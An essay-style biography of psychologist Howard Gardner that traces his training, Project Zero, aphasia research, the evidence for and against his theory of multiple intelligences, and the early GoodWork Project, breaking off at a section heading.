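# Howard Gardner: his career, his theory of multiple intelligences and his path to writing about AI

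## How was Howard Gardner trained, and how did he reach a Harvard professorship?

Howard Gardner (born July 11, 1943, in Scranton, Pennsylvania) is an American developmental psychologist who has spent nearly his whole career at Harvard University. He is best known for his theory of multiple intelligences. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he argued that people have several relatively independent mental capacities, whereas most psychologists measured a single general intelligence. In a 2018 Harvard Gazette interview, *The greatest gift you can have is a good education*, he said that the theory appealed to educators but that psychologists never liked it. Since *Frames of Mind*, he has also written about creativity, leadership, ethics at work and universities, and in recent years about artificial intelligence.

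### The psychology of his student years

Developmental psychologists study how people's thinking, language, feelings and behavior change with age, mostly in children. When Gardner took up the subject in the 1960s, psychologists were arguing about how to study the mind.

One established method was the IQ test, in which a person solves short problems, such as defining words, continuing a series of numbers or fitting shapes together. The tester compares the result with those of other people of the same age, on a scale where 100 is the average. Measuring mental abilities this way is called psychometrics. Gardner encountered it at thirteen, when his parents took him to Hoboken, New Jersey, for a week of testing. A psychologist then told them that he could probably do almost anything but that his greatest gifts were clerical. Gardner told this story in a public conversation with the psychologist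 Steven Pinker, recorded in the Mind Brain Behavior Initiative's *Transcript from the 2023 Mind Brain Behavior Distinguished Harvard Lecture Event* (2023). He commented that he is very good at checking boxes and not very interested in psychometrics.

The other established approach was behaviorism, led by B. F. Skinner, which studied only what an observer can see. A child or an animal does something, a reward or a punishment follows, and the behavior becomes more or less frequent. Skinner thought this was enough to explain learning, without reference to mental processes. (Gardner took a second look at Skinner in 2026.) Cognitive psychologists replied that explaining how a person understands a new sentence or solves an unfamiliar problem requires describing what the person remembers, how they picture the problem and which rules they apply. They still ran experiments, but they treated behavior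 as evidence about thought. At Harvard, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and George Miller opened a Center for Cognitive Studies around 1960, and scholars from several disciplines came for a year or more at a time. Gardner's short history of the field, as Coutts (2017) reports it in *Project Zero Turns 50*, also moves from rewards, punishments and intelligence tests to an interest in what lies behind behavior.

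### Erikson, Bruner and Piaget

Gardner entered Harvard College in 1961 expecting to become a lawyer. He began in history but started to doubt the choice when the sophomore tutorial turned to how historians write history. On a teacher's advice, he moved to Social Relations, a since-abolished concentration that combined sociology, anthropology and psychology. He audited a great many courses but never took a conventional psychology course. He graduated with highest honors in 1965.

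Gardner's tutor for the last two years was the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson, who coined the phrase "identity crisis". Erikson had never gone to college. He had been a wandering artist in Europe, taught at a school in Vienna run by Sigmund Freud's daughter Anna, and trained with her as a child analyst. In *Childhood and Society* (1950) he described stages of development that all children pass through and the forms these take in different cultures. Under his influence Gardner read and wrote mostly in the psychoanalytic tradition and applied to graduate school in clinical psychology. That plan soon fell through, but Erikson's example as a scholar who ignored the borders between fields stayed with him. In Harvard Gazette's *Howard Gardner* (2013), Gardner said he was still using the ideas of Erikson and of another Harvard teacher, the sociologist David Riesman.

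Bruner changed Gardner's plans, more or less by accident. The psycholinguist David McNeill, while giving Gardner a lift, mentioned that Bruner was hiring for the summer, and Bruner took Gardner on after talking to him for about three minutes. In the summer of 1965, weeks after graduating, Gardner was at a school in Newton, Massachusetts, helping to develop "Man: A Course of Study", a curriculum that made ideas from psychology, linguistics and anthropology accessible to ten-year-olds. Bruner's team built it around three questions: what makes human beings human, how they got to be that way, and how they can be made more so. Conservative politicians later attacked the course for presenting people as products of evolution, and according to Pinker the dispute reached Congress.

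Gardner has described that summer as arguably the most intense and informative period of his intellectual development. He came out of it a cognitive psychologist with a lasting interest in schools. In *Early Stops on My Quest for Mind* (The Real World of College), he compares cognitive psychology to the senior common room and psychoanalysis to the room with the couch. He also copied Bruner's collaborative, non-confrontational way of running a research group.

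He spent 1965–66 at the London School of Economics on a fellowship, reading philosophy and sociology. He also read the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, and in 1966 he traveled to Geneva and sat in on Piaget's weekly seminar. Piaget set children small problems and asked them to explain their answers. In a well-known one, the experimenter rolls a ball of clay into a sausage and asks whether there is still the same amount of clay. Children typically say no until about the age of seven, when they start to say yes and can give a reason. Piaget concluded from many such results that children go through four stages in a fixed order, with scientific thinking as the highest point. Infants know the world through their senses and movements; small children can use words and images but do not yet reason consistently; schoolchildren reason logically about concrete things; and adolescents reason logically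 about hypothetical ones. He thought of each stage as a general logical structure, so a child who had reached it would reason in the new way about all sorts of subjects.

Gardner calls Piaget probably the biggest single intellectual influence on him, but says he spent decades trying to prove him wrong. The disagreement began with Piaget's top stage of development. Gardner was a serious pianist as a boy and taught piano on and off until 1969. In *Multiple Intelligences* (2016), he recalls wondering what human development would look like if its high point were artistic rather than scientific thinking. His later theory also rejected Piaget's assumption that a stage applies to all kinds of thinking, since Gardner came to think that a mind has several kinds of ability.

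He returned to Harvard in 1966 for a doctorate in developmental psychology, which he finished in 1971. His adviser was Roger Brown, a social psychologist and one of the first people to study systematically how children learn to talk. Brown's students visited the homes of three children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, and recorded their speech over a long period. Dozens of later studies drew on the transcripts. Brown wrote unusually well, and Gardner credited him with protecting students who cared about putting things into words.

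### Project Zero

Few developmental psychologists in the 1960s were interested in the arts. Gardner came to the subject through Susanne Langer's *Philosophy in a New Key*, which his freshman writing teacher had assigned. Hough (2024), in *Essential Howard Gardner*, describes Langer as the first woman to win professional recognition as an American philosopher. She argued that people understand the world through many kinds of symbols, and that music, ritual and images, like language, each carry meaning in their own way. Gardner had no personal relationship with her, but he credits her with showing him how music works and considers her influence on him equal to anyone's.

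Having read Langer also helped Gardner get a job. Early in 1967, one of his professors mentioned that Nelson Goodman, a philosopher at Brandeis University, wanted research assistants for a project on the arts. Goodman asked Gardner whether he had read any philosophy. Gardner recalls in *Harvard Project Zero* (2016) that Goodman groaned when he named the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, but that the mood improved when he remembered to mention Langer.

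Goodman was an analytic philosopher whose methods were close to those of mathematics and logic, and he had run his father's Boston art gallery for thirteen years. In *Languages of Art* (1968), a study of symbol systems, he asked how a painting, a musical score or a diagram refers to things, and by what rules. He ended by suggesting that psychologists might investigate the skills each system requires and whether those skills help or hinder one another. Project Zero was his attempt to do this. It opened at the Harvard Graduate School of Education in the fall of 1967, with money from the Old Dominion Foundation. Its first purpose, according to McHugh, Abramowitz and colleagues in *Project Zero* (2020), was fundamental research on education in the arts. Goodman meant the name as a joke, because he thought plenty of art teachers knew what they were doing but the general knowledge anyone could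 pass on about it amounted to zero.

Gardner and David Perkins, a graduate student in artificial intelligence at MIT, were the first research assistants. Gardner likes to say they were unpaid, though in 2023 he added that this was not true. In his earlier history, however, he reports that he found letters between the dean and the foundation that described them as volunteers.

For its first four years the project was a loose group of about a dozen people. They met as often as once a week to discuss concepts that cut across the arts, such as style, metaphor, rhythm and expression, and they ran small experiments. Perkins looked for the visual cues that let people perceive the corner of a cube. Gardner studied whether young children are sensitive to artistic style, first in painting (he published on this in 1970) and then in music and literature. He took from Goodman part of this research program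 and a standard of prose. Goodman told him that he stopped reading at the first sentence he could not understand, and Gardner has repeated the warning to his own students ever since. He was more careful about Goodman's manner. Meetings started exactly on time, and when Gardner invited the psychologist of art Rudolf Arnheim to speak, Goodman and a colleague harshly attacked his arguments.

In 1971 Goodman handed the project over to Perkins and Gardner, who then had to find the money for it. Perkins directed it alone for a year, and Gardner joined him in 1972. Perkins ran a team working on cognitive skills, and Gardner ran one studying how children develop artistic and symbolic abilities. Federal research grants funded the project through the 1970s, and it survived a new dean who wanted to shut down an arts project run by two young researchers without faculty posts.

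Accounts of when Gardner stopped leading Project Zero vary, apparently because they count different jobs as leading it. He and Perkins were co-directors until 2000. Gardner then became senior director and stayed on the governing committees until June 2023, and the Harvard Ethics Center's *Howard E. Gardner* still lists him as senior director. Project Zero's staff page, *Meet Your PZers*, lists Liz Dawes Duraisingh and Carrie James as co-directors, and Gardner and Perkins as researchers who have been there since 1967.

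### The aphasia unit

The other half of Gardner's research began with a talk by the neurologist Norman Geschwind. Early in 1969 Gardner and Goodman had become curious about new findings on how the two halves of the brain divide their work, and they invited Geschwind to explain them. He spoke about artists who had suffered brain damage, among them the composer Maurice Ravel and the painter Lovis Corinth. Gardner had been trying to work out what skills go into making art. These are very hard to tell apart in healthy people because they all operate at once, but an injury can separate them. By the end of the day he was rethinking his career, and after the doctorate he took a postdoctoral fellowship with Geschwind instead of a teaching job. Brown and the philosopher Jerry Fodor advised against it, questioning what anyone could learn from brain damage.

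From 1971 to 1991 Gardner worked at the Boston Veterans Administration Hospital, in a unit for the study of aphasia, the loss or impairment of language after a brain injury. The hospital was one of the world's centers for such research. Gardner calls each case an "experiment in nature", in which the researcher locates the damage and then tests what the patient can and cannot do. Damage to the language areas can leave a patient able to sing, while damage to areas that serve music can leave speech intact. Together, the two patterns suggest that speech and singing depend at least partly on different parts of the brain. If researchers saw only patients who had lost speech but could still sing, singing might simply be the easier task, and so the last to go in any injury.

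For years Gardner saw patients in the morning and children at Project Zero in the afternoon. Some studies included both groups, such as a 1974 paper on how children and aphasic patients name objects and symbols. The children's abilities were uneven too, and some wrote well while others drew or danced well. Gardner says these experiences gradually weakened his idea of intelligence as a single thing, but he also says he never thought about it explicitly at the time, so hindsight has probably made the story tidier. The patients are the stronger evidence, because they show that injury can damage some abilities and spare others. This doesn't establish how far abilities vary independently in people with healthy brains, which is what an IQ tester would want to know, and an impression that some children draw well and others write well doesn't settle it either.

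Gardner describes the theory of multiple intelligences as an attempt to study empirically the symbol-using skills that Goodman had identified by analysis. He says he did this by studying child development, as Piaget and Bruner had, and brain damage, as Geschwind had. Goodman called the result "the theory of multiple stupidities", but Bruner and Geschwind were sympathetic to it.

### Books, a fellowship and a chair

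*The Quest for Mind* (1973) earned Gardner a modest reputation as a reliable synthesizer of other people's work. It grew out of a 1970 article comparing Piaget with the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who looked for common logical patterns in the myths and kinship rules of distant societies. Gardner presented both as rationalists in the tradition of Descartes, looking for the formal structures beneath what children say and the myths peoples tell. He mailed the article to both men, and both replied on April 10, 1970. Lévi-Strauss wrote, among other things, that this kind of criticism made him shrug. Gardner now thinks he was too impressed by the two men's taste for logical formulas, and he sees his move into neurology as another search for a solid foundation.

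Gardner drew on his work at the hospital to write *The Shattered Mind*, which his *Curriculum Vitae* (2019) dates to 1975. The book explains to general readers how different brain injuries affect thinking. Pinker, who still recommends it, points out that Gardner wrote it before Oliver Sacks was widely known and when psychologists tended to treat the mind as pure software.

Gardner had no regular post at Harvard during this period. He was a lecturer at the education school from 1974 and a senior research associate from 1977, and he depended heavily on grants. He followed a conventional academic career at Boston University's medical school, where he rose from assistant professor of neurology in 1975 to full professor in 1984, although he was not a physician.

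In 1981 he won a MacArthur Fellowship, which newspapers call the "genius" grant. The MacArthur Foundation pays fellows directly, not through their institutions, and they may spend the money as they like. Selectors look for exceptional creativity, a record that promises important further work, and a likelihood that the money will help, according to UT Austin's *MacArthur Fellows Program*, and fellows may even use the money to change fields. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *A Tribute to Howard Gardner* (2019) places him in the inaugural cohort, which is correct if that cohort includes everyone selected in the first year. The MacArthur Foundation's *Howard Gardner* lists him in the class of December 1981.

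*Frames of Mind* came out midway through the fellowship, which ran until 1986. That year, the Graduate School of Education made Gardner a professor of education, nineteen years after he had started there as Goodman's research assistant.

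## What did Frames of Mind claim, and does the evidence support it?

*Frames of Mind* grew out of a large grant that the Bernard van Leer Foundation, a Dutch charity, gave a group at the Harvard Graduate School of Education in 1979 to study human potential. Gardner's part was to write a book on what biology and the behavioral sciences had established about human thinking. He and his younger colleagues reviewed research on the brain, genetics, anthropology and psychology, looking for the best way to divide up the mind's abilities. He had a draft by 1981, as he recalled in *Multiple Intelligences After Twenty Years* (2003).

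Gardner no longer remembers when he decided to call these abilities "intelligences". In *Multiple Intelligences in 2026*, an interview for a Chinese journal, he said that if he had proposed a theory of multiple talents, even his critics would have agreed and dropped the topic. Instead, he had challenged the psychologists who measure intelligence and believe there is only one.

### General intelligence

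Those psychologists used the singular because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904. The table below illustrates it with invented numbers for four tests.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Spatial puzzles | Memory for melodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | | | |
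| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | | |
| Spatial puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | |
| Memory for melodies | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 1 |

A correlation of 0 means that a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. All six correlations here are positive, and they can be reproduced from one number per test: 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for spatial puzzles and 0.3 for melodies. Multiplying the numbers for any two tests gives their correlation, so the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Psychometricians call these numbers the tests' loadings on a general factor, g. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in scores that g accounts for, which is 64 percent for vocabulary, 9 percent for melodies and about 40 percent on average across the four tests. Real data fit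 this pattern less exactly, but g typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences.

This summarizes how people's scores vary together but doesn't explain why. A single mental resource could produce this pattern, and so could several overlapping processes, or differences in health and schooling. But if the abilities were independent, the correlations between them would be close to zero.

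### What counts as an intelligence

Gardner defined an intelligence as a potential, partly biological, for processing information of some kind. People use it to solve problems or make things that their culture values. The part about culture does some work in the theory. Brain damage can destroy the ability to recognize faces while sparing others, but Gardner ruled that ability out because cultures don't much value it. (He is himself unable to recognize faces.)

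The book named seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skilled use of the body and hands), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Everyone has all seven, to different degrees. Writers on intelligence had concentrated on language and logic, which Gardner liked to call the strengths of a law professor. During a sabbatical in 1994–95, he added an eighth, the naturalist intelligence, which people use to distinguish plants, animals or cloud formations. He thinks city dwellers use it to tell apart cars and sweaters.

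To get onto the list, a candidate had to do reasonably well on eight criteria. Here they are, with musical intelligence as the example.

| Criterion | What Gardner looked for | Musical intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation by brain damage | Injuries that destroy the ability and spare others, or the reverse | Some patients lose speech and can still sing; others lose music and keep speech |
| Savants and prodigies | People with an extreme level of this one ability | The violinist Yehudi Menuhin was performing internationally by about ten |
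| Core operations | Basic operations on one kind of material | Telling apart pitches, rhythms and tone colors |
| Developmental course | A path of its own from beginner to expert | Toddlers sing scraps of tunes, most children learn the songs around them, and a few train for years |
| Evolutionary history | Traces in early humans or other species | Stone Age flutes, birdsong |
| Experimental evidence | Tasks that disrupt each other when they need the same ability, and otherwise don't | Hearing other tones makes people forget a tone; hearing spoken numbers does so much less |
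| Psychometric evidence | Scores that correlate within the ability and less with other abilities | Music tests correlate rather weakly with IQ tests |
| Symbol system | A code that carries the ability's content | Written music |

Some of these entries are much stronger than others. The patients and the memory experiments are good evidence that the mind handles tones partly by separate means. Menuhin and birdsong are weaker evidence, because a prodigy may also have a high IQ and birdsong evolved separately from human music. The psychologist Russell Warne makes a similar complaint about the evidence on language in *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind*, a chapter hosted by the test vendor RIOT IQ. He praises Gardner's account of children's language development as excellent but points out that it would fit many theories of intelligence.

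Gardner also has no rule for adding up the criteria. He kept adjusting them as he learned more about the abilities, and he concedes that deciding whether an ability qualifies is a judgment call. This is clearest with existential intelligence, the ability to think about big questions such as why people live and die. In 2003 he found the evidence for it suggestive and counted eight and a half intelligences in total. In *Multiple Intelligences at 40, Howard Gardner at 80* (2023), he explained that he had never reviewed the evidence for it as carefully as for the other eight. Deciding on the naturalist intelligence had taken a year, and he did not have another year to spend. He still considers existential intelligence plausible, but he has stopped evaluating new candidates.

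### Teachers and psychologists

Gardner has said that the chapters on education were almost an afterthought and that teachers' interest surprised him. Within about a year he met a group of teachers from Indianapolis who went on to open the Key School, the first school organized around the theory. He told such visitors that he was a psychologist and they were the educators. He also ran Project Spectrum with the psychologist David Feldman and others, which assessed young children's intelligences through fifteen tasks meant to feel as natural as possible. This work took so much time and money that Gardner decided to leave testing to others.

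The theory is still popular with teachers. Waterhouse (2023), in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*, cites surveys in which 94 percent of teachers in Quebec said they used it and 90 percent of trainee teachers in the United States planned to. Gardner recommends teaching each child in ways that suit their strengths, and teaching the most important topics in several ways. Around 2000, a journalist in China told him that American parents used the theory to choose which of a child's intelligences to encourage, while Chinese parents saw eight areas in which their child had to excel.

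By the mid-1990s Gardner was objecting to some uses of his theory. He found it offensive to assign characteristic intelligences to racial or ethnic groups. He also objected to talk of "learning styles", the idea that pupils are, for example, visual or auditory learners. According to Petrovic-Dzerdz (2018), in *Should we retire the term "Multiple Intelligences", as well?*, he urged educators in a 2013 *Washington Post* article to drop the word "styles". A style is supposed to be a person's preferred way of taking in any material, whereas an intelligence is how well the person handles a certain kind of material, through whichever sense it arrives. In *Multiple Intelligences*, his 2025 post on new evidence from neuroscience, Gardner points out that a blind person can have excellent spatial ability and that deaf people are fluent in sign language. He allows that music depends more on hearing,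 though deaf people can still appreciate rhythm.

This distinction is sound, but Gardner's teaching advice comes closer to learning styles than the theory does. Waterhouse quotes his suggestion that a musical student might best learn programming by programming a simple tune. The evidence for matching lessons to learners in this way is poor. Most published classroom studies report better learning. In one, 46 first-year nursing students whose teachers used multiple-intelligences methods scored higher than 44 conventionally taught students on three tests of clinical skills. But Ferrero, Vadillo and León, who reviewed such studies in 2021, found that most had too few pupils, unsuitable control groups or unreliable measures. Waterhouse adds that novelty, repetition and enthusiastic teachers could account for the gains. Gardner doubts that randomized trials suit this kind of teaching.

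Psychologists who study intelligence have mostly rejected the theory or ignored it. Gardner found that a 2023 textbook by Haier, Colom and Hunt dismissed his work after one brief paragraph for having no objective scientific evidence. He replied in *The "Science" of Human Intelligence* (2024) that his book was a work of synthesis rather than of science, and that short-answer tests are not the only way to study the mind. But a synthesis can still make testable claims, and Gardner had made one. In 1993 he and Joseph Walters wrote that if appropriate assessments showed a significant correlation among the intelligences, their supposed independence "would be invalidated".

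### Testing for independence

Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon published the main test of this in 2006. They gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate measure of general cognitive ability. Most areas included nonverbal tests, so poor reading alone would not lower every score. Visser reported in her thesis, titled *Beyond g* like the article, that every purely cognitive test correlated with general ability and that the analysis produced a large g factor. The two tests with the highest loadings on it were a test of mathematical reasoning and a classification task from the naturalist area, and the second result is awkward for Gardner. The musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one intrapersonal test did not correlate significantly with general ability.

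So Gardner's prediction failed for most of the list but held up for music and movement. Visser, Ashton and Vernon concluded that their results contradicted the claim of eight independent intelligences. Someone who considers music and movement talents rather than forms of intelligence would say that even the results for those two don't support Gardner, because the tests didn't measure intelligence. The study can't settle that disagreement, which is about what the word "intelligence" means.

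Gardner replied in the same journal that the tests had relied on linguistic and logical-mathematical abilities, so they would correlate whatever else they were meant to measure. He has a point in principle, since a written quiz about other people's feelings is partly a reading test. Visser and colleagues answered that what matters is whether people's scores rise and fall together, and they asked Gardner for his own measures. As Waterhouse notes, there are still no standard ones. Gardner says that written tests are acceptable for language, logic and perhaps space, and that people who know a child well are the best judges of the rest. This makes his theory hard to refute, but it also means he has no measurements showing that the intelligences are independent.

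Some researchers have tried tasks closer to the ones he favors. Almeida and colleagues (2010) gave 294 children a set of multiple-intelligences tasks and a conventional test battery. They found no general factor across the two sets; the conventional tests formed one factor and the multiple-intelligences tasks formed another. I think this only partly supports Gardner, because his tasks seem to measure something that ordinary tests miss, but they group together instead of splitting into separate abilities. Castejón, Pérez and Gilar (2010) tried several statistical models on similar tasks, and none fit very well. The best allowed for some distinct abilities that correlated with one another.

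In 2026 Gardner said that any informed psychometrician would concede that linguistic, logical and spatial faculties are separate, and that strength in one does not predict strength in the others. Psychometricians do distinguish these abilities, but he is wrong about test scores. People who score well in one tend to score well in the others, which is why psychometricians propose a general factor, g.

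### Brains

Gardner gives more weight to evidence about the brain than to test scores, and Waterhouse challenged the theory on that ground in 2023, calling it a neuromyth, a popular but unscientific belief about how the brain works. Waterhouse argues that the theory was respectable in 1983, when many neuroscientists expected to find a separate module for each kind of thinking, but became a myth as evidence accumulated that brain networks each serve many purposes. For instance, a 2013 analysis of more than 2,000 imaging studies found that every region of the brain took part in a variety of tasks. According to Waterhouse, nobody has directly tested whether each intelligence has its own basis in the brain.

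Gardner answers that he cited brain evidence but never claimed that multiple intelligences was a neurological theory. Waterhouse has the stronger case here, because she found a passage in which Gardner wrote that each intelligence clearly involves "dedicated neural networks". The two had already argued in 2006, when Gardner and Moran's *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory* defended the theory as a synthesis of findings from many disciplines. Waterhouse replied that people come up with theories by reading research, and that testing those theories is a separate job.

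Supporters have tried to fill the gap by matching existing brain studies to the intelligences. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* reports a good match across more than 500 studies. Waterhouse objects that an earlier review of this kind, covering 318 studies, did not explain how they were chosen. The review also assigned linguistic intelligence eight regions that together make up nearly the whole brain, which is too much to count as a dedicated network.

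Gardner's own recent evidence is better, though only some of it supports him. His 2025 post draws on *Built to Adapt*, a review of brain research by Hauptman, Liu and Bedny (2024). The review describes systems that evolution prepared for particular purposes, such as language, but that remain flexible enough to work through speech, signing or braille. This supports Gardner's view that an intelligence is not tied to one of the senses. But the review also describes a system in the frontal and parietal lobes used for reasoning about all sorts of material. Gardner recognizes that critics could call this the basis of IQ, but says that in his terms it is simply logical-mathematical intelligence. The system is just as general under that name, and a believer in g could accept the same findings without changing their view.

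In August 2026 Gardner announced new support for his theory in *The Dissociation between Linguistic Intelligence and Logical-Mathematical Intelligence*. The paper he cites is a review, Fedorenko and Varley's *Language and thought are not the same thing* (2016), which describes people with almost no language who can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and appreciate music. But the experiments he describes come from a newer study by Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*.

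Kean and colleagues worked with two people, aged 50 and 78, who had severe aphasia after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Both scored at or below chance on understanding sentences. In one task they saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7. They had to work out the rule and test it on new lists. They did as well as a control group and could convey the rules by gesture or with a sketch, according to *Separating logic and language* from MIT's McGovern Institute. The control group was 40 adults without brain injuries, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*. On a second task, completing patterns of shapes, the two patients got 25 and 26 out of 30.

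The team also scanned healthy adults, roughly twenty for each task, after locating the language areas in each person's brain. Those areas responded strongly to sentences but showed little or no response to harder logic problems. Waterhouse's case looks weaker here, because it included the claim that no separate language network exists. The disagreement may arise partly because some studies pool many people's scans, which can blur neighboring areas together. Locating the areas in each person separately avoids this problem.

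This is good evidence that adults can reason without using language, and Gardner is entitled to cite it. It tells us less about his theory as a whole:

- Language and logic were the easiest pair to separate. Psychometricians already distinguish verbal ability from reasoning. The dispute is mostly about music, movement and the naturalist intelligence, which Kean and colleagues did not test.
- Working out rules used a network that serves many kinds of demanding task, while drawing conclusions from premises used other regions. Logical-mathematical intelligence may therefore be more than one thing, and part of it looks rather general. The pattern task, as it happens, came from a standard IQ test.
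- Separate brain systems can still produce correlated scores. The heart and the lungs are different organs, but people with a strong heart tend to have good lungs too. Kean and colleagues compared tasks within a brain, whereas g describes differences between people.

I think the last point is the most important in the dispute. Gardner and his critics have each spent decades producing evidence that the other side could accept without changing its position much, since studies of patients with brain damage can't refute g and correlations between test scores can't show that the mind has only one mechanism.

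### What evidence could settle

Gardner now says that no experiment, or "sheaf of experiments", could prove the theory right or wrong, and compares it to work in geology and evolutionary biology. But geologists test their theories by checking what else should be true if those theories are right, and Gardner himself names checks of this kind. He would merge musical and spatial intelligence if they turned out to correlate highly, split logic from mathematics if they proved to be different capacities, and revise the theory if he became convinced that a central mechanism routinely combined the intelligences.

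Researchers can therefore test whether an injury removes one ability and spares another, whether scores for different abilities correlate, whether the parts of an intelligence belong together, and whether matching lessons to pupils helps them learn. The evidence on injuries favors Gardner for language, logic and music. The evidence on scores goes against him for most of the intelligences he listed, and the evidence on teaching is too weak to justify how schools use the theory. Rousseau (2021), in *"Neuromyths" and Multiple Intelligences (MI) Theory*, similarly treats the theory as a legitimate scientific hypothesis and the matching of lessons to intelligences as a myth.

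Some questions about the theory concern how to use the word "intelligence", such as whether a gifted dancer is intelligent or talented, and whether an ability has to matter to a culture before it counts. Experiments can't settle them, and Gardner has sometimes treated them as choices of definition. In *Frames of Mind* he called the intelligences "useful fictions" for discussing abilities that blend into one another. By that standard the list only has to be useful, and many teachers have found it so. But Gardner also writes that the intelligences have dedicated neural networks, which is a factual claim. So far he has supported it well for language and much less well for most of the others.

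## What did Gardner work on after multiple intelligences, and how was it recognized?

The theory of multiple intelligences describes people's abilities but doesn't address how they choose to use them. Gardner has pointed out that Goethe and Joseph Goebbels were both masters of the German language, but Goethe used it to write great literature and Goebbels used it to spread hatred. From the early 1990s Gardner studied how people use their abilities, first in the careers of famous people and then in ordinary professional work.

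### Creators and leaders

*Creating Minds* (1993) follows seven people who transformed their fields, one for each intelligence on Gardner's original list: Einstein, Picasso, Stravinsky, Freud, T. S. Eliot, the dancer Martha Graham and Gandhi. Gardner argued that ability was only part of the explanation. The seven typically spent about ten years mastering their field before a breakthrough, relied on someone who supported them while they made it, and sacrificed much of their personal lives. The book's obvious weakness is that Gardner didn't compare them with equally gifted people who worked just as hard but didn't transform their fields.

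He also borrowed the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea that creativity depends on a domain and a field as well as the creative person. A domain is an area such as physics or painting, with its own knowledge and rules. The field is made up of the teachers, critics and editors who decide which new work to accept.

*Leading Minds* (1995), written with Emma Laskin, covers eleven leaders, including Margaret Thatcher, Martin Luther King Jr. and the anthropologist Margaret Mead. It argues that leaders change people's minds mainly through stories about who the group is and where it is going, and that followers also look at whether the leader's own life fits the story.

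### The GoodWork Project

Probably the worst misuse of his theory that Gardner encountered was an educational program in Australia, apparently adopted throughout one state. It listed the intelligences that each ethnic group supposedly had and lacked. Gardner went on Australian television to denounce the program as pseudo-scientific, and soon learned that it had been cancelled. In *GoodWork*, Gardner (2010) gives such experiences as one reason for his next project.

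Politics was another. Gardner spent 1994–95 at a research center in Stanford, California, with Csikszentmihalyi and William Damon, a psychologist who studies moral development. That year the Republicans won the House of Representatives under Newt Gingrich, who wanted to leave almost everything except defense and security to the market. The three psychologists did not oppose markets but doubted that they should govern every part of life. Gardner adds that they were middle-aged, with grown or nearly grown children, and that social scientists often take up ethics at that stage.

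In 1995, Gardner and his colleagues began a study of what they called "humane creativity". It became the GoodWork Project, which examined how professionals manage to do good work when market forces are strong and little else restrains those forces. Five of the first six foundations they approached were not interested, but the Hewlett Foundation gave them a grant, and more than two dozen other donors eventually contributed.

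One donor was the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, whose J. Epstein Foundation appears in the project's 2010 acknowledgments. In an email to the New York Times for *Epstein craved Harvard connections. Many there were eager to help* (2026), Gardner said that after Epstein's 2006 arrest, he told Epstein he could accept no more donations, though they "remained in loose touch for some years". He said the 2019 sex-trafficking charges against Epstein horrified him and that he often asked himself why he had not suspected anything like this.

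By the end of 2006 the researchers had interviewed more than 1,200 people across the United States. They completed studies of journalism, genetics, theater, business, higher education and philanthropy, and smaller ones of medicine, law and schoolteaching. The interviews usually lasted well over an hour and covered people's goals, the obstacles they faced, their mentors and the people or principles they felt responsible to. Some participants also ranked their values or responded to ethical dilemmas.

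The team looked for people whose colleagues considered them good workers, but did not check whether they deserved the reputation. Gardner says this was because the team were not investigative journalists, and because thoughtful professionals can explain what good work involves even if their own record is flawed. This is reasonable, but the interviews therefore show what professionals believe about their work, not how often they behave well.

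### Geneticists and journalists

The project's main explanatory idea was alignment, meaning that good work is easiest when four influences on a worker push in the same direction. In its overview of the findings, the GoodWork Project (2011) lists these influences as the standards of the profession, the behavior of colleagues and gatekeepers, the worker's own values, and outside pressures such as pay.

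The first two professions the team studied, in the late 1990s, were in nearly opposite situations. Scientists, government funders, shareholders and the public all wanted genetics research that would lead to longer and healthier lives. More than one geneticist said the only obstacles were personal limitations. Journalists wanted to investigate important stories and report them accurately, but they felt that owners cared only about profit and audiences wanted scandal. Many said they would like to leave the profession.

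In 1997 a Chicago television station put Jerry Springer, a talk-show host whose guests sometimes fought on air, on its newscast. The anchor Carol Marin denounced the decision during a broadcast and resigned. The station lost viewers, and Springer soon withdrew. The team presents Marin as upholding the standards of journalism against outside pressure. It contrasts her with Patricia Smith, a *Boston Globe* columnist who resigned in 1998 after she was found to have invented some of the people in her columns. The overview partly blames editors who encouraged imaginative writing without worrying enough about the facts. This seems generous to Smith, since one of the first rules journalists learn is not to invent people.

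Genetics also shows a limit of the idea, because when everyone wants a project to succeed, nobody has much reason to ask what could go wrong. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a volunteer with a rare liver disorder, died in a gene therapy experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. One of the scientists responsible had a financial stake in a company that helped fund the work, and investigators found many breaches of federal research rules. The team includes this case in its overview but still describes genetics at the time as well aligned. In their interviews, the researchers did notice that senior geneticists worried surprisingly little about possible harm and thought that society or legislators should take responsibility for how others used their discoveries.

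Younger people worried the team more. Most could explain what honest work required, but a significant minority thought they couldn't risk it until they had succeeded. One high-school student, Kate, had heard that the judges of a science competition did not give prizes for experiments on live animals. She experimented on mice anyway, reported the results as a reanalysis of old data, and won an award. She had no regrets and blamed the judges' standards.

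Some results were less predictable. Actors were unusually committed to their work, though they could barely expect to earn a living, while foundation grant makers were often uneasy despite having secure jobs. The team attributed this unease to philanthropy's lack of agreed standards, which makes it hard for grant makers to tell whether they are doing well. Journalists and doctors complained about advertising, costs and bureaucracy, but very few mentioned the larger economic changes behind them.

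### The three tests

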